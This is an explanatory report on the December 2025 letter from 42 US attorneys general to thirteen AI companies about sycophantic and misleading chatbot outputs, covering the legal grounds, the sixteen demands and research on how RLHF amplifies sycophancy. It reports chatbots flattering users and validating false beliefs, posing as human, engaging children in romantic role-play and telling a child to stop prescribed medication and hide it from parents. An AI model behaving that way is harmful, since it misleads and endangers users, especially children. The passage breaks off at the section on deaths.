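# The December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general on sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs

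## State attorneys general and chatbots before the letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users, mislead them or pose as human. They cited reports implicating such chatbots in deaths and psychological harm, warned the companies that they might be breaking state law, and asked for 16 safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). The letter followed more than six months of pressure from many of the same offices, nearly all of it about children.

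A chatbot is a program that converses with users by text or voice. Sycophancy is the tendency of its underlying model to seek a user's approval, through agreement or flattery, at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The attorneys general blamed this partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters prefer to be told they are right, this training makes the model more likely to tell them so. The attorneys general also objected to "delusional" outputs, using the word for outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot's claims to be a person, and not as a diagnosis of the user.

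### What an attorney general can do

An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory and belongs to the nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists duties that include advising state agencies, handling criminal appeals, and bringing civil suits on the state's behalf. The duty most relevant to chatbots is consumer protection. State statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorneys general of every state and the District of Columbia can enforce them in court, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law course text. Because these statutes are worded generally, an office can try to apply them to a chatbot without waiting for its legislature to pass an AI law, though a judge may not agree that a flattering answer is a deceptive practice.

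*Consumer Protection* (Stempson 2018), a chapter of NAAG's handbook on the attorney general's office, describes how a case proceeds. The main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, a subpoena that an attorney general can issue before filing suit. Many offices can use it to compel documents, sworn statements and written answers. Most private litigants have no such power. It is very useful for investigating chatbot companies, because they keep their training records and test results in-house.

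The attorney general's office and the company typically settle in one of two ways. The company may sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, and the state files no complaint. If the company later breaks that assurance, the breach is typically enough evidence that the company violated the law, unless the company rebuts it. Alternatively, the state files a complaint and the two sides agree to a consent decree. A company that breaches the decree risks contempt of court. The results can include court orders to change a practice, refunds to consumers and payments to the states. Attorneys general can also sue under a state's old inherent power to protect people who cannot protect themselves, and under some federal statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

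Limited staff is a major reason for states to act jointly. According to Stempson, a state's consumer-protection division may have anywhere from two to 45 people. A group of states can pool resources, let a few lead states do most of the work, and hold a company to one standard across state lines. Defendants sometimes ask for joint treatment so they can settle every state's claims at once. In 2013, for instance, 30 attorneys general settled with Toyota over sudden acceleration in its cars. The company accepted a ban on misrepresenting its vehicles' safety and paid the states $29 million on top of restitution to consumers.

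Staff in one or more attorney general's offices draft a joint policy letter, and NAAG helps them organise calls and collect signatures, as former state lawyers explain in Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*. People often mistakenly speak of NAAG as the author of these joint efforts. A letter can go out on NAAG letterhead if a bipartisan group of at least 36 attorneys general agrees to it.

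### Letters as warnings, and the opioid precedent

A joint letter has no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out in reporting on the December letter. But it creates a record that a company was warned about a particular harm, which makes it harder for the company to tell a court years later that it did not know. The attorneys general's offices are fairly open about this. In the headline of *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025), about an earlier chatbot letter, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote of putting AI companies "on Notice".

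Gizmodo compared the December letter to one about opioids, NAAG's *Prescription Opioid Epidemic* (2017). Thirty-seven attorneys general addressed that letter, dated 18 September, to America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade group. They asked it to encourage its members to revise their payment and coverage rules so that doctors would have reason to prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. They mentioned their duty to protect patients from unfair or deceptive practices, promised to use all their powers, and proposed a dialogue. They did not accuse any particular insurer of breaking the law.

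The letter was part of a larger effort. The states were already investigating drug makers and distributors, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys general in 37 states urge insurance industry to do more*. At about the same time, New York's attorney general wrote to the three largest pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers and employers, to ask how they were addressing the crisis.

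In October, within weeks of the letter, the insurers' trade group announced a scheme for measuring prescriptions against federal guidelines, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *AHIP Launches Initiative To Combat Opioid Crisis* (2017). The timing suggests a response to the letter, but the announcement did not mention it. The scheme also did not quite meet the request, because it tracked what doctors prescribed, while the attorneys general had asked about what insurers paid for.

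Lawsuits took far longer. NAAG (2017) named nine states as leaders of the letter, and at least four of the nine eventually sued pharmacy benefit managers:

- Arkansas sued Optum and Express Scripts in June 2024, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Sues Pharmacy Benefit Managers* (2024).
- Kentucky sued Express Scripts that September and added OptumRx in November, as reported by Schreiner (2024), in *Kentucky attorney general targets another big pharmacy benefit manager in opioid-related lawsuit*.
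- Utah sued companies affiliated with both firms in December 2024, according to the Utah Attorney General's *Opioid litigation*.
- West Virginia, which had already sued Express Scripts, sued Optum's parent company on 8 December 2025, as Knauth reported for Reuters.

West Virginia filed that last suit one day before the date on the December letter, which the state's attorney general, JB McCuskey, signed. McCuskey alleged negligence and violations of the state's consumer-protection act and federal racketeering law in his office's *Attorney General files lawsuit against United Health*. He said that Optum had received "a fair opportunity to take responsibility" before the state sued. He did not mention the 2017 letter, but an earlier warning helps an office claim that a company had such an opportunity.

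The letter did not necessarily lead to the lawsuits, which came some seven or eight years later and were against benefit managers, whereas the letter had gone to a trade group. The largest settlement on Utah's timeline, worth $26 billion nationally in 2021, came from three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, to whom the 37 attorneys general had not written. The precedent supports only the weaker claim that attorneys general who sign a letter of this kind may keep pursuing the subject for years, even if the industry replies promptly and politely.

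### From Meta's chatbots to the August letter

Attorneys general addressed AI's risks to children before they turned to chatbots. In September 2023, 54 of them asked Congress to study how people use AI to create child sexual abuse material. In April 2025, the journalist Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that chatbots on Meta's platforms would engage in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as children. Some of these chatbots spoke in the voices of celebrities.

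Twenty-eight states wrote to Meta on 27 May, on the letterhead of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). They asked six questions, including whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether users under 18 could still access it, and whether the company intended to stop them. They requested answers by 10 June. Almost all the evidence behind the questions came from the newspaper, which had reported conversations with test accounts and warnings that Meta staff had reportedly given to the company's leadership. The states cited no investigation of their own.

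Firmer evidence came in August, when Horwitz, by then writing for Reuters, obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Chatbots could also produce false material as long as they acknowledged that it was untrue.

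Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said such conversations should never have been allowed. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone conceded that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

The rules made it much harder for the company to call a chatbot's misbehaviour in a reporter's test an unintended fault, because they permitted the behaviour in writing and the company's lawyers had approved them. It remained unclear whether the conduct was illegal. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Horwitz that a platform which produces troubling material differs from one which lets users post it, but that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

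The August letter followed on the 25th. NAAG sent it on behalf of a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general led by Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, Illinois's Kwame Raoul, North Carolina's Jeff Jackson and South Carolina's Alan Wilson. The text that NAAG (2025) published is addressed to thirteen companies: Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity AI, Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Replika and Luka. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) has the same list, though some accounts at the time gave eleven or twelve companies. The December letter went to the same thirteen. They include makers of general-purpose assistants as well as companies such as Replika, whose chatbots serve as companions and sometimes as romantic partners.

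The attorneys general relied mainly on Meta's rules. They wrote that internal documents had revealed Meta's approval of assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. This is slightly imprecise, because the quoted words match Horwitz's summary of the passages that Meta removed, and the age appears in his report in a single example of an acceptable reply. The claim is still accurate in substance, since Meta had admitted that the passages existed. The attorneys general also cited two lawsuits. One, against Google, alleged that a sexualised chatbot had steered a teenager towards suicide. The other alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had suggested to a teenager that killing his parents would be justified or desirable. No court had yet decided either claim.

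The attorneys general said that the conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws, and that companies that profit from children's attention have legal duties to those children as consumers. They added that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is not excusable just because a machine does it. The letter closed with the warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The word "knowingly" matters because a company that had read the letter would have a harder time pleading ignorance.

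The attorneys general felt urgency partly because they regretted the slow response to social media, where they admitted that "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough". *State AGs Again Urge Action to Protect Kids* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) discusses the letter alongside the states' earlier efforts to regulate social media. Days before the letter, 27 states had filed a brief defending a Florida law that restricts children's accounts on certain social media platforms, after a lower court blocked the law on free-speech grounds.

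The August letter was strongly worded but asked for very little. The attorneys general urged the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent" and to err on the side of safety, but they listed no measures and set no deadline for a reply. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* noted these omissions when the second letter appeared. Companies could agree with the August letter without changing anything. In 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, for example, Replika said that it shared the commitment to protecting children and had designed its product exclusively for adults.

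### What was new in December

In a footnote to the August letter, the attorneys general wrote that Meta's rules also let chatbots create "verifiably false" content. They set the point aside as outside the letter's scope, but said that many of them would address it. Thirty-four of the 44 offices signed again in December, when the main complaint was about sycophancy and false and misleading outputs. A good part of the December letter still dealt with sexualised talk with children. But several of the deaths it cited were of adults, and the attorneys general wrote that the harm extended to people "without prior vulnerabilities".

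Sycophancy is harder for a company to fix than romantic role-play with minors. A developer can ban such role-play and enforce the ban, though imperfectly, by checking ages and filtering conversations. Sycophancy is a matter of degree. It can appear in a conversation about medication or a business plan as easily as in one about love, and an agreeable answer is sometimes also correct. The attorneys general attributed the problem to how developers train their models, which a filter on forbidden subjects would not change.

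The attorneys general also became more specific in December. Their letter listed sixteen safeguards and asked thirteen companies to confirm by 16 January 2026 that they would adopt them. The states had given Meta a deadline in May, but only to provide information.

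## What the letter of 9 December 2025 said and who signed it

Two Republicans, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, led the December letter with two Democrats, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts. They asked the companies to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Sunday said there that the makers of chatbots have "a responsibility to ensure products are safe before going to market". McCuskey made nearly the same point in the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards*. The attorneys general asked for warnings and recalls, which makes sense if a chatbot is a consumer product like any other.

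### Signers and addressees

The 42 signers came from 38 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Among early accounts, 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General* mistakenly called all 42 jurisdictions states and left out Nevada, and the law firm Fox Rothschild miscounted the states as 40.

Twelve states did not sign: Arizona, California, Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Maine, Nebraska, North Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin. The absence of Tennessee and North Carolina is a little surprising, because their attorneys general had helped lead the August letter. But not signing is poor evidence of disagreement, since Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska were among eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly over sycophancy (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). William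 Tong exaggerated when he described the letter as the consensus of "nearly every attorney general" in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), because about a quarter of the states did not sign.

The thirteen addressees were the same as in August. Luka makes Replika, so the thirteen names cover twelve businesses, although the attorneys general gave a separate address for each. Fox Rothschild warned that a business using another company's chatbot to deal with consumers might also be liable for the chatbot's outputs, but the attorneys general did not discuss such businesses.

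### Two broad definitions

The Attorneys General (2025) defined their main terms in footnotes. Sycophancy is when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which it may do by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers. A sycophantic model can flatter users, but it can also validate their doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions or reinforce negative emotions in unintended ways. A delusional output is "either false or likely to mislead the user". The term includes anthropomorphic outputs, in which a chatbot presents itself as a person or as having human feelings.

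The definition of sycophancy is hard to apply because it concerns what a model pursues, which a transcript does not show. A reader can see that a chatbot agreed with a user, but not whether it agreed to win approval or because the user was right. The word "single-mindedly" would also exclude most models if taken literally, since developers also train them for goals other than approval.

The definition of "delusional output" is too broad because it covers almost any mistake. A wrong date, an arithmetic error and an invented court case all qualify, whether or not anyone believes them or is harmed. Read strictly, the definition even covers a villain's lies in a short story that the user requested. The term is also confusing. At one point the attorneys general wrote of delusional outputs that "encouraged users' delusions", using the same word for a software error and a psychiatric symptom.

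The attorneys general narrowed some of their demands. They wanted tests, warnings and notices for "potentially harmful" outputs, and recalls for "dangerous" ones. But they asked for a public log of incidents without any such limit.

The attorneys general classed both kinds of output as dark patterns, meaning design features that steer users against their own interests or impair their free choice. This classification connects the outputs to consumer-protection law, but it fits awkwardly because designers choose typical dark patterns, such as a hidden cancel button, whereas the attorneys general acknowledged that developers may not intend sycophancy. Their case would be stronger against a company that saw the problem in its own tests and released the model anyway.

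### The legal grounds

The attorneys general did not accuse any one company of a specific violation. They listed four duties under state statutes and common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions:

- to warn users of risks;
- to avoid marketing defective products;
- to refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices;
- to safeguard children's privacy online.

They were "concerned" that the companies were breaching these duties by allowing widespread sycophantic and delusional outputs.

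The attorneys general also wrote that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to shoot up a factory or use drugs, or to coerce someone into suicide. These laws would be difficult to apply to chatbots because crimes of encouragement generally require intent. A chatbot cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone on the company's staff had that intent.

The attorneys general added that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. This is too sweeping, since licensing laws usually apply to people who practise a profession or claim its title, not to friends who advise each other.

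Finally, the attorneys general cited two states' laws for protecting children online. By their account, Maryland prohibits companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests and requires impact assessments, while Vermont imposes a duty of care towards children. They also argued that a chatbot which tells children to keep secrets violates parental rights. The Supreme Court decisions cited for this argument limit what governments may do to families, so the decisions support it only by analogy.

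### How the law might apply to one conversation

In one incident in the letter, a bot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. The attorneys general cited a report on Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. A state suing over this incident would first have to prove that the conversation took place. It would probably also need to show that a real child in the state was using the account, and that the incident was part of a pattern.

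*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a private suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, gives some idea of what else a court would require. In an *Order* (2025) dated 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether they were legally sufficient.

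Deception is the most natural claim for an attorney general. Under Florida's statute, a private plaintiff must show a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Attorneys general can often obtain an injunction or penalty without proving an individual loss, though the rules vary by state. But bad advice is not necessarily a deceptive business practice. Conway accepted the deception claim in *Garcia* because the boy's mother alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed it. The state would have a better case over the medication advice if the bot had posed as a doctor, or if the company had assured parents that children's accounts were safe.

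On a failure-to-warn claim, the state would have to show that the missing warning caused the harm. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, a plaintiff loses if they did not read the warnings provided or already knew of the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, which was enough at that stage. Parents in the medication case could probably make the same allegation.

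Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from its ideas or expressions. To bring a product-defect claim, the state would therefore have to blame something like a missing safeguard on children's accounts, not just the bot's words.

Children's privacy law would help only if the company had also mishandled the child's data, for example by collecting it without the required parental consent. Criminal law is a poor fit because skipping prescribed medication is not a crime, so encouraging it is not solicitation. The licensing argument is more promising, but the state would have to persuade a court that a company practises medicine or therapy when its software gives advice. A family made a similar argument in an October 2026 suit, alleging that ChatGPT had effectively practised medicine without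 a licence when it advised a woman with epilepsy about her medication. She later died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The Maryland code, as the attorneys general described it, fits best. It is hard to argue that secretly stopping prescribed treatment is in a child's best interests, and the state would not have to show that the bot had misled anyone. In Vermont, the case would depend on whether the company had taken enough care.

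### Free speech

The attorneys general did not discuss the two most obvious defences, the First Amendment and Section 230. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court judgments in private suits. Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, it would probably defeat most injury claims, unless plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

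The attorneys general cited the *Garcia* order only as a source for the boy's death, though it was the most useful ruling they had on free speech. The defendants argued that users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but required it to show that the output was speech. The defendants compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway faulted them for not explaining how the output resembled these protected forms of expression.

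She also drew on a Supreme Court concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what to remove. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage of the case.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, argued in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for a court is who the speaker is. Goldman also rejected the distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that nobody can describe the supposed defect without describing what the app expresses. FIRE, a free-speech group, filed a brief arguing that the court had failed to appreciate what its decision meant for free speech.

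Goldman's second objection is persuasive when applied to sycophancy. A developer creates the tendency through its training choices, which look like design, but users encounter it only as words. A state would say it was challenging the training method, and the company would reply that the state wanted to punish it for agreeing with people.

No higher court will decide the question in *Garcia*, because the parties notified the court of a settlement on 7 January 2026 and the case was closed, according to a later *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Courts may still decide it in other cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits that accuse OpenAI of making a dangerous product, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge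 refused to halt another wrongful-death suit against the company, but on procedural grounds, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

That October, a widow suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI had argued in the same litigation that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

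Even if chatbot output is speech, a company can be liable for some of it, because the law has long penalised defamation and fraud. In July 2026 a Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents in letting the activist Robby Starbuck sue over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). States can also avoid much of the argument over whether a model's output is speech by targeting what a company says about its chatbot. The October 2026 state suits mainly accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain.

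### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields companies from liability over comments, ads, pictures and videos on their platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). It protects them as hosts of other people's content, so a chatbot company is in a weaker position because its own software composes the answers. Even the custom characters users create on Character.AI rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, according to the allegations in *Garcia*.

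Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that Conway did not address Section 230. Some of the more relevant rulings come from advertising disputes. In March 2026, a federal judge in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful ads. If other courts agree, platforms may lose Section 230's protection for ads that their own tools produce, according to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge made no findings of fact and that the ruling does not bind other courts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts more widely have been reluctant to apply the statute early in such cases.

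A state can also base its case on a product's design. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, Bloomberg Law reported. The First Amendment looks like a more serious obstacle for the attorneys general than Section 230.

### The sixteen demands

The attorneys general gave the companies 38 days, until 16 January 2026, to commit to the sixteen safeguards, and specified no penalty for refusing. The demands for documents and disclosures are mostly easy to check, but those about a model's behaviour are much harder to verify or carry out.

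Four demands deal with development and recall. Companies should adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs and train everyone who provides feedback for RLHF in those policies. They should also test models before release, adopt policies against dark patterns, and recall products whose dangerous outputs they cannot stem. An outsider could confirm that a policy or test exists, but would struggle to judge its quality. The attorneys general presumably meant the training for paid raters, but they treated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as feedback for RLHF, so a literal reading would require companies to train their users too.

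The attorneys general wanted recall procedures with "provable track records of success" and pointed to a federal checklist for consumer goods. A chatbot can be easier to recall than a physical product because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers without collecting anything from customers, but it cannot do this with a model that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model may also disrupt businesses that have built products on it. The attorneys general did not say how many dangerous outputs should trigger a recall, or how severe they must be.

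The attorneys general demanded a permanent warning on the screen where people type and direct notice to every user exposed to a potentially harmful output. The warning is about the easiest of their demands to check, since anyone can open the app and look. Notifying users is far harder, because the company would have to search private conversations, judge which outputs were harmful, and find a way to reach people who had no account. It would be more practical to notify everyone who had used a particular model once the company found a serious fault in it.

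The attorneys general also asked companies to separate "revenue optimization" from safety decisions. They did not explain how, and it is hard to see what full separation would mean, since delaying or withdrawing a model costs money. They made a more concrete related demand that companies name executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs and tie staff and leadership performance measures to safety outcomes. A state could verify this from internal records.

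Four more demands would open the companies to outside scrutiny:

- independent audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can review, and freedom for outside researchers to test models before release and publish without company approval;
- public logs of incidents and fixes, response timelines (for example, 24 hours for high-risk outputs), details of changes to training, and complaint statistics;
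- public reporting of datasets and of areas where a model might show bias, sycophancy or delusions;
- a public commitment to release safety test results before a model's launch.

The last of these is simple to check, because anyone can see whether the results appeared before the launch. The incident log depends on how "delusional output" is defined. If every false answer counts, a complete log would include an enormous number of trivial errors, and the serious ones would be hard to find. Companies would probably also resist publishing details of their training data, because competitors could use them.

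One of the letter's demands covers both protection for employees and contractors who raise concerns and complaint channels for users, including anonymous ones. An investigator could test the channels by submitting complaints, but would find it harder to establish whether staff feel safe using them.

The remaining three demands concern children. The attorneys general want companies to prevent unlawful outputs on child-related accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. Test accounts can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. The attorneys general also want companies to publish a protocol on "whether and when" they will tell parents, police or mental health professionals about conversations involving illegal drug use, threats of violence or self-harm. Anyone could easily check that a protocol exists, but a company could satisfy the wording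 by publishing a protocol of never reporting anything.

Lastly, the attorneys general said chatbots should adapt their conversations to users' ages, so that young children do not see the same levels of violent and sexual output as adults. They did not say how companies should find out which users are children, which they would need to know to do this. Even a slight reduction for young children would technically satisfy the wording.

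## The evidence that sycophantic chatbots harm users

The attorneys general argued that RLHF makes chatbots sycophantic and that sycophantic chatbots have contributed to deaths. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People often rate agreement highly, so RLHF teaches a model to agree with users even when they are wrong.
2. When a user holds a dangerous belief, the model's agreement strengthens it.
3. The user acts on the belief, and someone comes to harm.

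Researchers understand fairly well how a model learns to agree with users. They have also shown that this agreement makes people more certain that they are right, though mostly in ordinary quarrels. The claim that it has caused deaths rests mainly on news reports and untested allegations.

### How training amplifies a mild preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. The numbers used here to illustrate its formulas are invented.

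Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that validates it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The developer uses such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here the validating reply scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

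The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If this training works perfectly, the result is:

new odds of validation = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the model validates the belief by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that validated the belief half the time before training does so about 98% of the time afterward, even though four in ten raters preferred the correction.

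The result depends heavily on the inputs. If raters prefer validation by only 52 to 48, the model validates the belief about 69% of the time. Changing only the penalty weight, from 0.1 to 1, gives 60%. If raters instead prefer the correction by 60 to 40, the model validates the belief less than 2% of the time. Training also has little effect on a model that almost never validated the belief before.

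Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

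### What raters reward

The attorneys general wrote that RLHF "is known to encourage" outputs that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. They cited *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which makes the milder claim that human feedback "can encourage" such outputs.

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Newer models have since replaced all five. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

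To find out why chatbots are sycophantic, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by much. They then tested how the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

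Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed. The attorneys general did not mention these complications.

Meta researchers have since questioned how much human raters are to blame for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preference data and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In the set that leaned most toward agreement, collected by Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. In the Community Alignment set, the two shares were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

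Invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the sort people make when they ask a chatbot for personal advice, were a worrying exception. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer to such claims by 23 percentage points, while raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Meta, which employs the researchers, received the December letter and so has an interest in the answer. Their figures also do not rule out RLHF as a cause, since training can turn a slight preference into a large one. But they suggest that the attorneys general focused too narrowly on it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without further training. They also found that AI judges, which developers can use in place of human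 raters, may reward agreement if told to value qualities such as empathy. Training human raters about sycophancy, as the attorneys general demanded, would fix neither problem.

### The GPT-4o update

The attorneys general's best evidence about a real product came from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and within days withdrew it for being too sycophantic. The attorneys general took several phrases in their definition of sycophancy from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), including "validating doubts" and "fueling anger".

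The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake the model should correct.

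OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and a full rollback began the next day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

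The episode shows that a company can make a widely used product more sycophantic by accident, and that users may like the result at first. The faulty version explains little of the harm described in the letter, because it was available for only a few days. But the version OpenAI restored had the problem too. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update.

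OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly brought it back after complaints. OpenAI (2026) said some paying subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth", but announced that the model would leave ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026 because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Decoder, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "some users really love" the model and that it was harming others. By then it was the subject of nearly a dozen lawsuits, according to Futurism. Outside developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

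### DarkBench

The attorneys general cited *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) when they called sycophantic outputs dark patterns. Kran and colleagues used language models to help write 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. They gave the prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the answers, including their own.

Sycophancy was the least common of the six behaviours in DarkBench, appearing in 13% of conversations on average and 16% for GPT-4o. Chatbots tried to foster a false sense of friendship in 77% and presented themselves as people in 35%. The prompts were designed to elicit these behaviours, so the rates do not show how often ordinary users encounter them. DarkBench also did not measure the effects on users. Its results support the attorneys general's complaint about chatbots posing as human more strongly than their complaint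 about flattery.

### The deaths cited in the letter

The Attorneys General listed five fatal incidents, in which six people died, and wrote that reports had "implicated" chatbots. In a press release about the letter, the Pennsylvania Attorney General made a stronger causal claim, referring to interactions that "led to" self-harm and violence.

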